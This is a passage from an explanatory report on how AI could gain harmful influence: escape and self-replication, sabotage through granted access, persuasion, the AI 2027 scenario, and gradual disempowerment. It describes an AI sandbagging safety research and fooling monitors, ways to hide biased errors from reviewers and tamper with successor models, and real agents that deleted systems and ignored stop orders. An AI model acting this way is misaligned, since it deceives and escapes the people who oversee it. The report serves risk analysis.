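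AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a retelling of the story addressed the possible objection that Sable is too unlike today's models. In the retelling, Sable reasons in text, runs as many separate copies and retrains its own weights, all of which are closer to what current systems can do. AI in Context concludes that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario.

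### What would hold an escaped AI back

The argument is most convincing if the AI is already far more capable than people when it escapes. If the first AI to try is only about as capable as a skilled human criminal, it will face the same problems as human criminals and will also have to pay for its hardware.

That cost is a bigger obstacle to running many copies than to keeping one running. The 13 processors needed for a terabyte of weights would fit in two ordinary AI servers, and *The Closing Window* says it is very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster that nobody monitors. But a thousand such installations would need 13,000 processors and cost around $1 million a day. Each installation could serve several agents at once, but the developer could still run far more copies of the same model in its own data centres. An escaped AI could save money by switching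 to a smaller model, but it would lose some of the ability that had made it dangerous.

An AI that rents its hardware also depends on companies that can refuse to serve it. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI, note that the reasoning of the most capable agents passes through a small number of cloud providers. They consider these providers the most reliable place to detect an AI operating outside human control. Providers would still have to recognise the AI among their customers, and Air and colleagues note that large transfers of model weights are routine in the AI industry. An AI that ran entirely on private machines would be much harder for outsiders to detect.

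Companies could also work together to defend themselves by warning one another, repairing the weaknesses that copies exploit and freezing the copies' accounts. This would shorten the average life of a copy, so a population that was barely growing might start to shrink. The number of defenders matters less if the AI can hide from all of them, and a widely scattered population could be extremely hard to remove completely.

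In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory write that defence planning has focused on human adversaries, and that a powerful rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. Yet if the AI's copies need money and rented machines, defenders have many more places to intervene than a threat of punishment would give them.

The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variation on the scenario *AI 2027*, describes self-replicating AIs spreading from mid-2026. When Bollinger and colleagues published their study in June 2026, nobody had confirmed a case of an AI operating outside human control in the sense they studied. The timeline was closer to reality about what AIs could do, since Air and colleagues had shown in May that an openly released model could copy itself from one country to another.

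## Harm through access the AI was given

People who trust an AI supply its computers and give it whatever access its work requires, so it doesn't have to find hardware, pay for it and avoid being deleted, as an escaped AI would. It could use that access to do great harm while every safety measure kept running. Redwood Research argues that this would probably take a great many actions, so most of the harm would have to look like ordinary work.

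### Small errors in work that people rely on

An AI needs very little access to mislead people who use its reports, code or research results without redoing the work. The skewed intelligence analyses mentioned earlier are one example. Redwood Research suggests that an AI could also sabotage a company's safety research so that staff wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

Such errors are hard to spot because ordinary work contains errors too. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports a year on a rival country's army, and 5% contain a mistake. If the mistakes are accidental, about half will overstate the threat and half will understate it. A deceptive AI could make the same number of mistakes but overstate the threat in all 50. A reviewer who rechecked 100 reports would find about five mistakes in either case, so the error rate would look normal. The only clue would be that all five leaned the same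 way, which would happen by chance one time in 16.

A reviewer who rechecked 400 reports would find about 20 mistakes. If the mistakes were accidental, all 20 would lean the same way only about once in 500,000 cases. But the reviewer would have to think to check which way the mistakes leaned, and the AI could hide the pattern by adding a few that leaned the other way. The reviewer would also need to know the right answers, which in intelligence work may not be available for years.

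### Tampering with the next model

An AI that helps build its successor may have access to the training data, the training code or the system that scores the new model's answers. Changing any of these could affect how the new model behaves everywhere people use it, so this kind of sabotage might take only a few actions.

The tampering could go unnoticed because nobody can read a whole training set, and a small change to it may look like any other change. Its effect appears only in the new model's behaviour, perhaps only in situations that the testers never try. If they find a fault, they may blame the training method, since training often produces unintended behaviour.

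However, it would be much easier for an AI to damage its successor than to make it loyal. Making it loyal would require knowing how to give a new model particular goals, which human researchers cannot yet do reliably. A weaker AI might give its successor a dangerous flaw without being able to make it loyal.

### One fault in many copies

Copies of a model have the same weights, so an input that makes one copy misbehave may do the same to the others. Together they can cause a disaster even if each copy has only ordinary permissions and no hidden goal. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of one agent controlling almost every consumer device. If that agent misbehaved, it could destroy data on a catastrophic scale.

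Suppose 10,000 companies each use an agent that has a 1% chance of wiping the company's database in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 100 companies will lose their data, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. If the failures all come from one fault in a shared model, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that all 10,000 companies lose their data at once. The average is 100 in both cases, but only the shared fault could stop a whole economy. Each company faces the same 1% risk either way, so it has little reason to pay more for a different model.

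Testing more copies would not reveal a fault whose trigger is missing from the test, because every copy would pass.

In practice, though, copies of a model do not always act alike. In AISI's hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in only some of its runs. Most of the established users of the OpenAI agents' message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they had been exchanging messages, so that case is weak evidence on whether copies would fail together without contact.

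### Persuading the people it talks to

An AI needs only a conversation to influence its users. Unlike the AI-box games, recent large experiments have measured how well this works.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, describe four experiments in which AI models and people competed to persuade 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Discussions in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something non-political. The human debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, had been paid for about eight hours of research and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

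| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

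The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage but was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very poor at telling when their partner had made things up.

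In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again about four and a half months later, they found no effect on a new donation decision. In the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

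All these participants had agreed to discuss the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built their own chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

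The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a broader three-question measure showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved opinion on the payment by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot seldom got a chance to argue. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings, it raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic. When it did raise the subject, it was usually brief. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings (the top third) had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

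The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it, although the chatbot had been fairly discreet. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was much more obvious in May 2025, when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

The gap between 1 point and 21 is partly due to timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas many users in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times the average, but still less than a third of the open conversation's. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that most of the 21 points would also fade. Velez and colleagues add that participants knew they were in a study, and that a company could train a model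 to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions.

Neither experiment tested an AI that advises a government. A minister who asks an AI about policy every day raises the subject himself, which gives the AI many chances to influence him. He may also rely on its advice because he lacks the time or knowledge to check it. But he has colleagues and opponents who will argue back, and Velez and colleagues note that politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade. They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, where auditors can look for it. However, outsiders can question a public chatbot but not one on a secure government network.

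### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, gives the fullest account of an AI that gains power because people trust it. Its main writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises.

By September 2027 in the story, an American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies of it, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. OpenBrain tried to train Agent-4 to be honest, but outside a few easily checked areas it could reward only the appearance of honesty, and Agent-4 ended up with goals of its own. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility, including for the company's cybersecurity and the design of Agent-4's successor.

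Agent-4 does most of its work well but holds back on the small part of safety research that might succeed or expose it. An older model finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety tasks, as if it had been using some of its ability to do them badly. Tools that examine its internal activity also raise alarms, though these tools are known to give false alarms. A committee of company and government representatives hears the evidence and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

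Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to protect and expand Agent-4's power. OpenBrain uses three older models to monitor Agent-5, but two are too weak to understand it and the third is Agent-4. Agent-5 gives the committee evidence that it is trustworthy, receives more autonomy and becomes a daily adviser to senior officials. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument about the US in Beijing. The two sides' AIs eventually agree on a joint successor, which kills almost everyone in 2030, once it has a robot economy that can run without people. In a second ending, which branches off at the committee's decision, people remain in control.

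The writers deliberately did not give Agent-5 the power to convince anyone of anything. They say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. It mostly offers useful advice and tells officials what many of them already believe. The experiments on persuasion are therefore not enough to judge whether the story is plausible, because Agent-5 depends at least as much on its access and on the officials' fear of China.

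### What the evidence supports in the story

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the writers wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but it gives people something specific to examine.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks some of the details in its story against what happened. It found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the story, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, but scores on a standard coding test rose more slowly. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power, it estimates that the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence will come between mid-2028 and mid-2030, rather than in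 2027.

The group then shortened its timelines again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a later update from the AI Futures Project moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier still. Forecasters at FutureSearch had thought the scenario far-fetched and expected slower progress, but a year later one of them wrote that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality".

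These checks mostly concern abilities, money and computing power. They provide little evidence about whether a trusted AI would sabotage research or build a disloyal successor, because neither happens in the part of the story set in 2025. An AI could reach Agent-4's level of ability on schedule and still have no hidden goals.

Better evidence supports the story's account of how training goes wrong. OpenAI had rewarded its research model for cheating, much as OpenBrain rewards Agent-4 for appearing honest. But that model's agents were only trying to pass a test, whereas Agent-4 has to pursue a plan for months while doing good work and hiding its purpose from investigators.

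### Authorised agents that damaged live systems

Agents have already done damage with permissions that people gave them. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage in the company's cloud computing service after it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error, saying the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the *Financial Times* that this was at least the second disruption involving one of the company's AI tools. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that an agent connected to her email deleted messages against her instructions and kept running after she told it to stop, until she halted it manually.

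Like the coding agent that wiped a production database, these agents did damage without escaping. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in an issue brief that the potential damage from an agent's failure grows with the trust and permissions its user has granted. Amazon's explanation, which blames the permissions, is consistent with this, but the outage also required an agent that chose to delete the environment.

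These cases give much less support to the idea of an AI with a hidden plan. The agents gained nothing from the damage, and there is no sign that they tried to hide it. The cases were also easy to find because something stopped working or disappeared. A slightly biased report would leave no such sign, so the lack of known cases of subtle sabotage is only weak evidence that it does not happen. People can also misread the signs they see. Staff interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control say that people often dismiss misbehaviour in products as "glitches".

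### Whether an AI would have to earn its power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger depends on the power people give an AI, and that people should therefore focus on how they deploy it. They argue that an AI must prove reliable on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. For example, suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

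They also expect companies to limit an AI's access for commercial reasons, since a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using. This fits Amazon's response to its outage, which was to require senior staff to approve code changes made with AI. They consider defences outside the model more reliable than its training. For instance, a request for a persuasive email does not show whether the user will send it to customers or to victims of a fraud, but an email filter can still catch the fraud.

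In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. Yet in both accounts, people give an AI more power because it has performed well, though the accounts differ on how much good performance proves.

Suppose a company thinks a new agent has a 50% chance of being reliable, a 40% chance of being careless, and a 10% chance of being deceptive, in which case it will behave perfectly until it has more access. The company gives it a long trial on minor tasks, which a careless agent would certainly fail. If the agent passes, the chance that it is reliable rises from 50% to 83%, but the chance that it is deceptive also rises, from 10% to 17%. More minor tasks won't help the company tell whether the agent is reliable or deceptive unless a deceptive agent sometimes slips up.

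Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They note that developers can examine a model's internal workings, which investigators cannot do with a human suspect, and that better AI also improves the detection of deception. The events of 2026 give this view some support. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that rogue behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done.

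They also admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. Those admissions matter because the decisive sabotage in *AI 2027* takes place inside OpenBrain, before customers have access to Agent-4 or Agent-5. If deployment is the place to act, "deployment" has to include a company's own use of its models.

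### Competition for access

Rivalry may lead people to give an AI access before it has shown that it can be trusted. In *AI 2027*, the committee knows about the warning signs but fears losing its lead to China. Military leaders later agree to remove people from decisions, despite their discomfort, because they believe China will soon field weapons that they can resist only with Agent-5's help.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many industries, including meatpacking, mining and steamboats, have raced to cut safety. In their view, those races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. They also cite self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo took the lead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit.

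They accept that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to prove which harms a product caused. This weakens their reply for some of the routes in this section. A 13-hour outage resembles a car crash, since the cause can be traced and the company can be made to pay. A biased report or a successor the AI has tampered with is more like social media, and perhaps worse, because the harm may go unnoticed.

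They expect less of a race between countries because a country that deploys unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents itself, as with nuclear power. But they exclude military AI from their analysis, and some of the most dangerous access given to AI in *AI 2027* is military. A general who expects to face a better-armed enemy may accept a serious risk of accidents to avoid losing a war.

The race between companies has also been closer than *AI 2027* predicted. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the AI Futures Project estimated that the real lead among top American companies was zero to two months in early 2026. A company with a two-month lead that spends three months investigating a suspicious model will fall behind. But a close race gives customers several models to choose from, so a fault in one model is less likely to affect every customer.

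## Gradual transfer of decisions from people to AI

A company in a close race with competitors might keep handing decisions to AI even if no AI ever deceived it. Some researchers think people could passively lose control of their economies and governments in this way. Each transfer might make sense for the person who made it, and no system would have to escape, rebel or misuse its access.

### Goals that are easy to measure

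The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts by noting that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. An election campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that win votes. It can't use the same method to help a voter judge whether the candidate would be good for the country, because nobody can check the answer soon enough. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime.

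Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it makes trial and error far more powerful. An automated police force might reduce complaints by hiding its failures. Investors might own increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have influenced the world. People would notice these problems and choose better measures for a while, but eventually the system would become too complex for them to repair without AI, and that AI would also pursue something easy to measure. Because people really would be getting richer at first, informed observers could disagree about whether anything was wrong, and there might never be a moment when everyone recognised the failure.

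Christiano's post also describes a second, more violent scenario. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. These systems would make themselves useful until a war or natural disaster caused many of them to fail at once, leaving people unable to recover. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order and their automated forces ignore it. Both versions depend on AI systems with goals of their own, whereas his first scenario requires only badly chosen measures and a lot of optimisation.

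### Companies that serve one another

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, treated competition as central to the problem in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, software learns to do most of a manager's job. Companies that adopt it make deals faster, and the others fall behind. The most automated companies, which Critch calls the production web, begin to trade mainly with one another in materials, construction, electricity and robots, until they can operate without any business from outside the group.

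People get cheap goods from these companies, which makes harm hard to prove in court. Countries with loose rules attract the production web and grow rich, so stricter countries relax theirs. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

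Critch tells three versions of a story about automation. Managers lose their jobs first in one and engineers in another, and in the third, banks automate rather than fall behind. All three end the same way because competition pushes companies to automate, whoever goes first. If this is right, fixing or shutting down one AI system would achieve little, since a competitor would take its place.

In the discussion that followed, Christiano asked how companies whose AI served their shareholders could end up working against those shareholders. He argued that if food were running out, an AI that cared about its shareholders would put as much effort into growing food as into building factories. Critch replied that an automated chief executive might consult its board at first, but the board would find the meetings slow and tell it to manage without them. Each board might wish the others would stop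 doing this, yet the boards might fail to reach an agreement, partly because competition law restricts such deals.

Their disagreement depends largely on how much human oversight slows a company's growth. Suppose companies that consult people grow by 5% a year and start with 99% of the economy, while companies that don't consult anyone grow by 8% and start with 1%. The second group would take about 163 years to catch up, or about 18 years if it grew by 35% a year. Christiano thinks preserving human values would slow growth very little. Critch thinks it could slow growth a lot early on, when companies that care only about growth may quickly overtake the rest. Companies like these do not yet exist, so nobody has measured the effect.

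### Why institutions have needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from companies to society as a whole. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. People have some explicit control through votes and consumer choices, but they also have influence because employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and armies need soldiers. This second kind of influence disappears if AI can do the work better and more cheaply.

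The economy probably changes first. A company that replaces its staff with AI no longer has to offer wages and conditions that people will accept. As AI takes over management too, fewer people help decide what the company makes and for whom. People who have lost their wages also have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want.

As AI replaces workers, the state depends less on its citizens. Suppose taxes on wages supply half of a government's revenue. If half the workers refuse to pay, the government loses a quarter of its income and has to take them seriously. If AI replaces most workers and taxes on wages fall to a tenth of revenue, the same refusal costs the government only 5%. Strikes also put less pressure on the government when AI does most of the work, and a government with automated police and soldiers doesn't need to worry that they will refuse orders.

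*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to countries that live on oil, where governments can neglect citizens because they don't need their taxes. It says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia is still a useful example, because its citizens receive a lot from the state but have little say in how it is run. Norway also earns a lot from oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil and has remained one. Institutions that people build before losing their economic importance may therefore survive the loss.

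Culture has depended on people too. A belief that stopped its followers from working or raising children would tend to die out with them. If AI does the work, a society could survive with beliefs that harm its members. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch, and it could exploit their psychological weaknesses.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. When AI companies provide most of the tax revenue, ministers have more reason to give them what they want, including laws that require fewer human decisions and so speed up automation. AI-generated news and entertainment can make the change seem natural and make it harder for opponents to organise, which leaves the government freer to continue. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could end in permanent disempowerment and perhaps extinction. They say that making each AI do what its designers intend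 would not be enough to prevent this, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for doing so.

### A tax office that cannot go back

Suppose a government employs 10,000 caseworkers to assess taxes and decide benefit claims, and needs at least 6,000 to do this work by hand. It introduces an AI that is faster and makes fewer mistakes. The government doesn't dismiss anyone, but it stops hiring, and 10% of the remaining caseworkers leave each year. After four years it has about 6,560. After five it has about 5,900, and returning to manual decisions would mean recruiting and training new staff while claims went unpaid.

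Returning these decisions to people therefore becomes difficult during the fifth year, although nothing noticeable happens then. Taxes come in, claimants get their money sooner, and a minister is still formally responsible for every decision.

The government also uses AI to draft policy. The AI writes rules that fit each household's circumstances more closely, which is fairer but makes each case take 50% longer to decide by hand. The government would now need 9,000 caseworkers to return to manual decisions, and the number it employs falls below that in the second year. When the minister asks whether simpler rules would work, the AI that wrote the current rules may be the only adviser that understands them well enough to answer.

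So far, a determined government could still fix this problem, though it would be expensive. It could spend a few years training staff and simplifying the rules, or avoid the problem by always keeping enough caseworkers. Reversing the change becomes harder when those with the power to do it no longer want to. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to undo such changes because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, would oppose doing so. In this example, the opponents might include the companies that run the tax system and the claimants who like getting their money quickly.

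### Whether good advice would be enough

Tom Davidson's *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is the most detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson doubts that everyone could lose power if AI systems really served the people using them. In his view, the leaders of the US, China and the main AI companies would have truthful assistants, far more capable than any human adviser, who would warn them that they were about to lose control. The leaders would have strong reason to listen. He thinks this small group could probably reach an agreement, especially since they would deal with one another repeatedly and could punish anyone who broke it.

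He also argues that a slow change gives people time to respond. They will understand the problem better once it has begun, and will have better AI to help them. This is a good reason not to expect today's researchers to solve everything in advance. But the change at the tax office becomes hard to reverse while its services are still improving. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, where each loss of human control may be too subtle to notice until people have already given up their authority.

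Truthful advice also helps only if people want it and can act on it. Critch's boards know that they are giving up control, and their AI may warn them, but any board that slowed down alone would fall behind. A person's preferences can also conflict. A minister may want both a resilient tax office in ten years and lower spending before the next election. An assistant that follows her instructions could help her achieve either, and she may well choose lower spending.

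Some evidence suggests that people like help that weakens their own judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, make a moral judgement for the user or take over a decision that should reflect the user's own values. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe signs of this more favourably than usual. Companies that train their models on such ratings could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

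Davidson tries to construct the strongest version of the argument himself and finds it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, about 20 companies in several parts of the world compete to sell AI. Many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Those who give their AI the most freedom gain wealth and adopt beliefs that justify this, such as the belief that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as anything people want. People who object use less AI and fall behind.

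This version requires AI that serves people somewhat badly but doesn't seek power. Davidson doubts this would last, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Those systems would solve the problem if they were trustworthy enough, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

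### Ownership, votes and law

Losing wages would not make everyone poor. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn nothing, the income from their work goes to the people who own the capital. Even if AI systems did earn wages, companies could make more copies until competition drove those wages down, and governments could tax the rest. He concludes that the economic argument implies that a small group of people would become very rich, but does not explain how that group would lose its power too.

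He is right that lost wages alone don't show this. But most people own few assets and would depend on what the owners or the government chose to give them. Owners, in turn, depend on courts and officials to enforce their claims. A shareholder whose company stops paying dividends can sue, but if AI systems run the company, prepare the case and advise the judge, the result depends on whether those systems still serve the people they work for.

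Votes have a similar weakness. Citizens don't need jobs to vote, and a party could win an election by promising to bring back human caseworkers. But it would take office without enough trained staff, and it might lose the next election because payments arrived late. The law might require the minister to decide every case, but she could not read a million of them. In both examples, people keep their formal rights, but those rights become harder to use.

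### Loss of control or political change

People can hand over decisions without losing control, as they already do when they rely on accountants, doctors and civil servants. Davidson argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that was more competent and better motivated than human officials. Christiano accepts that the early stages of his scenario would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

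*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to restore it. By this test, a government that automates its tax office but can retrain its staff has made a political choice, even if a bad one. But it has lost control if every practical way to reverse that choice depends on systems or companies that can refuse.

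It also matters who has lost influence. If a few rulers command obedient AI and ignore everyone else, most citizens have lost power to those rulers, who can still steer, correct and stop the AI. This concentration of power might be just as bad for the citizens. Many of the mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe, especially the state's declining need for its citizens, explain this outcome better than one in which nobody is in charge.

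Another objection is that people would not stay passive for so long. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse and none that reduces it. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise, strike or elect governments that restrict AI. Their beliefs can matter as much as the facts, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval before the technology arrives.

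This makes it less likely that people would lose power gradually and without conflict, but a conflict could also end badly for those who resist. Strikes work because employers need workers, so they would be most effective early on, when the harm was still hard to see. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform and thinks some countries might slow down, but he predicts that those countries would fall behind economically and militarily. Opponents of automation would therefore probably have to win in several countries at about the same time.

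### When each person has a separate agent

Critch's scenario implies that AI agents can produce a bad result together even if each one tries to serve its own user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this part of the argument with five leading models in 77 simulated situations where several users shared a scarce resource. In one arrangement, a single agent acted for all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other.

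The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings were as follows.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a budget for AI use | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic whose patients give details over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

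In the fourth setting, where groups shared a food order or a booking, the single agent carried out a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

When agents shared a research budget, many of those in large groups did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had better overall results, though individual users were sometimes worse off.

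Better communication would not have prevented every failure. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 agents at the clinic failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, one of the agents had all the relevant facts by the end. Across all the clinic situations, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other, apparently because they could still read the shared patient notes.

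Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from relatives and to book the appointment before ending the call. These simple rules raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. For the research budget, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value let groups of four and eight beat the single agent, but not groups of sixteen.

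Agents can also do badly because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents saw the same record of a shared resource and chose how to use it. With a Gemini model, giving each agent a different number raised the average number of completed tasks from 5.04 to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number made little difference. Different numbers did not help Claude Haiku, whose agents all made the same choice every time.

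These experiments support Critch's claim that serving each user faithfully does not guarantee a good result for the group. They also count against Davidson's hope that AI will make agreement easy, at least for agents without clear instructions. But the simulated clinic had someone who could give every agent the same rules, and rival companies or countries often have no such authority. The experiments also lasted no longer than a simulated night or morning, and they measured how well agents shared resources, not whether people lost the ability to take decisions back.

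### Measuring delegation

Sharma and colleagues, who include Kulveit's co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, provide the largest direct measurement of how AI use may weaken people's control over their own decisions. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude using an automated tool that protected users' privacy. The most common severe problem was that a conversation could badly distort a user's beliefs, which occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. Rates were higher when people asked about personal matters such as relationships. Some users asked Claude to write dozens of romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged.

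In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe signs became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. The models may have changed, or the kinds of people who sent in ratings, or how much those people trusted AI.

The study mostly measured how a conversation might affect a user, because the researchers could seldom see what the user did next. They found a few people who later regretted sending messages that Claude had written. They did not count every loss of skill as disempowerment, since someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation can still go where she wants.

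Examining conversations is a sensible way to study individuals, but it would miss the problem in the tax office. A caseworker who asks an AI to check a claim may understand the answer, agree with it and act on her own values, so the conversation would show nothing wrong. The government's difficulty comes from the number of caseworkers who have left and the complexity of the rules, which don't appear in a chat. To measure it, researchers would need to know how many decisions an institution could still make without AI, how long it would take to restore the rest, and who could order it to do so. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that even for military AI, there is still no formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, so researchers do not yet agree on what to measure.

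## How each model changes the estimate of risk

Researchers have better measures of risk for the faster routes to harmful influence. To estimate the risk of escape, they count how often a model breaks out of a sandbox or copies itself to another machine. To estimate the risk from authorised use, they ask a model to sabotage work that people trust it with, record how often a monitor notices, and review what a company's AI agents can access. To estimate the risk from a gradual transfer of decisions to AI, they would need facts about society, such as how many tax offices could still work by hand.

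A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence about the other routes. For example, a model that can't get out of a simple sandbox may still write biased intelligence reports. Anyone who gives a single figure for the risk from AI has therefore chosen, perhaps unknowingly, which routes to count.

### A sum with three routes

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% through the AI escaping, 2% through access that people gave it, and 1% through people gradually handing decisions over to it. If the three are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 96.05%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.95%.

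Now suppose the developer builds much better sandboxes and cuts the risk of escape tenfold, to 0.1%. An assessment of escape alone would correctly show a 90% reduction in risk, but the total risk would fall by only 22%, to 3.08%.

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 3.95% |
| Escape risk cut tenfold | 3.08% |
| Escape risk eliminated | 2.98% |
| Granted-access risk halved | 2.97% |

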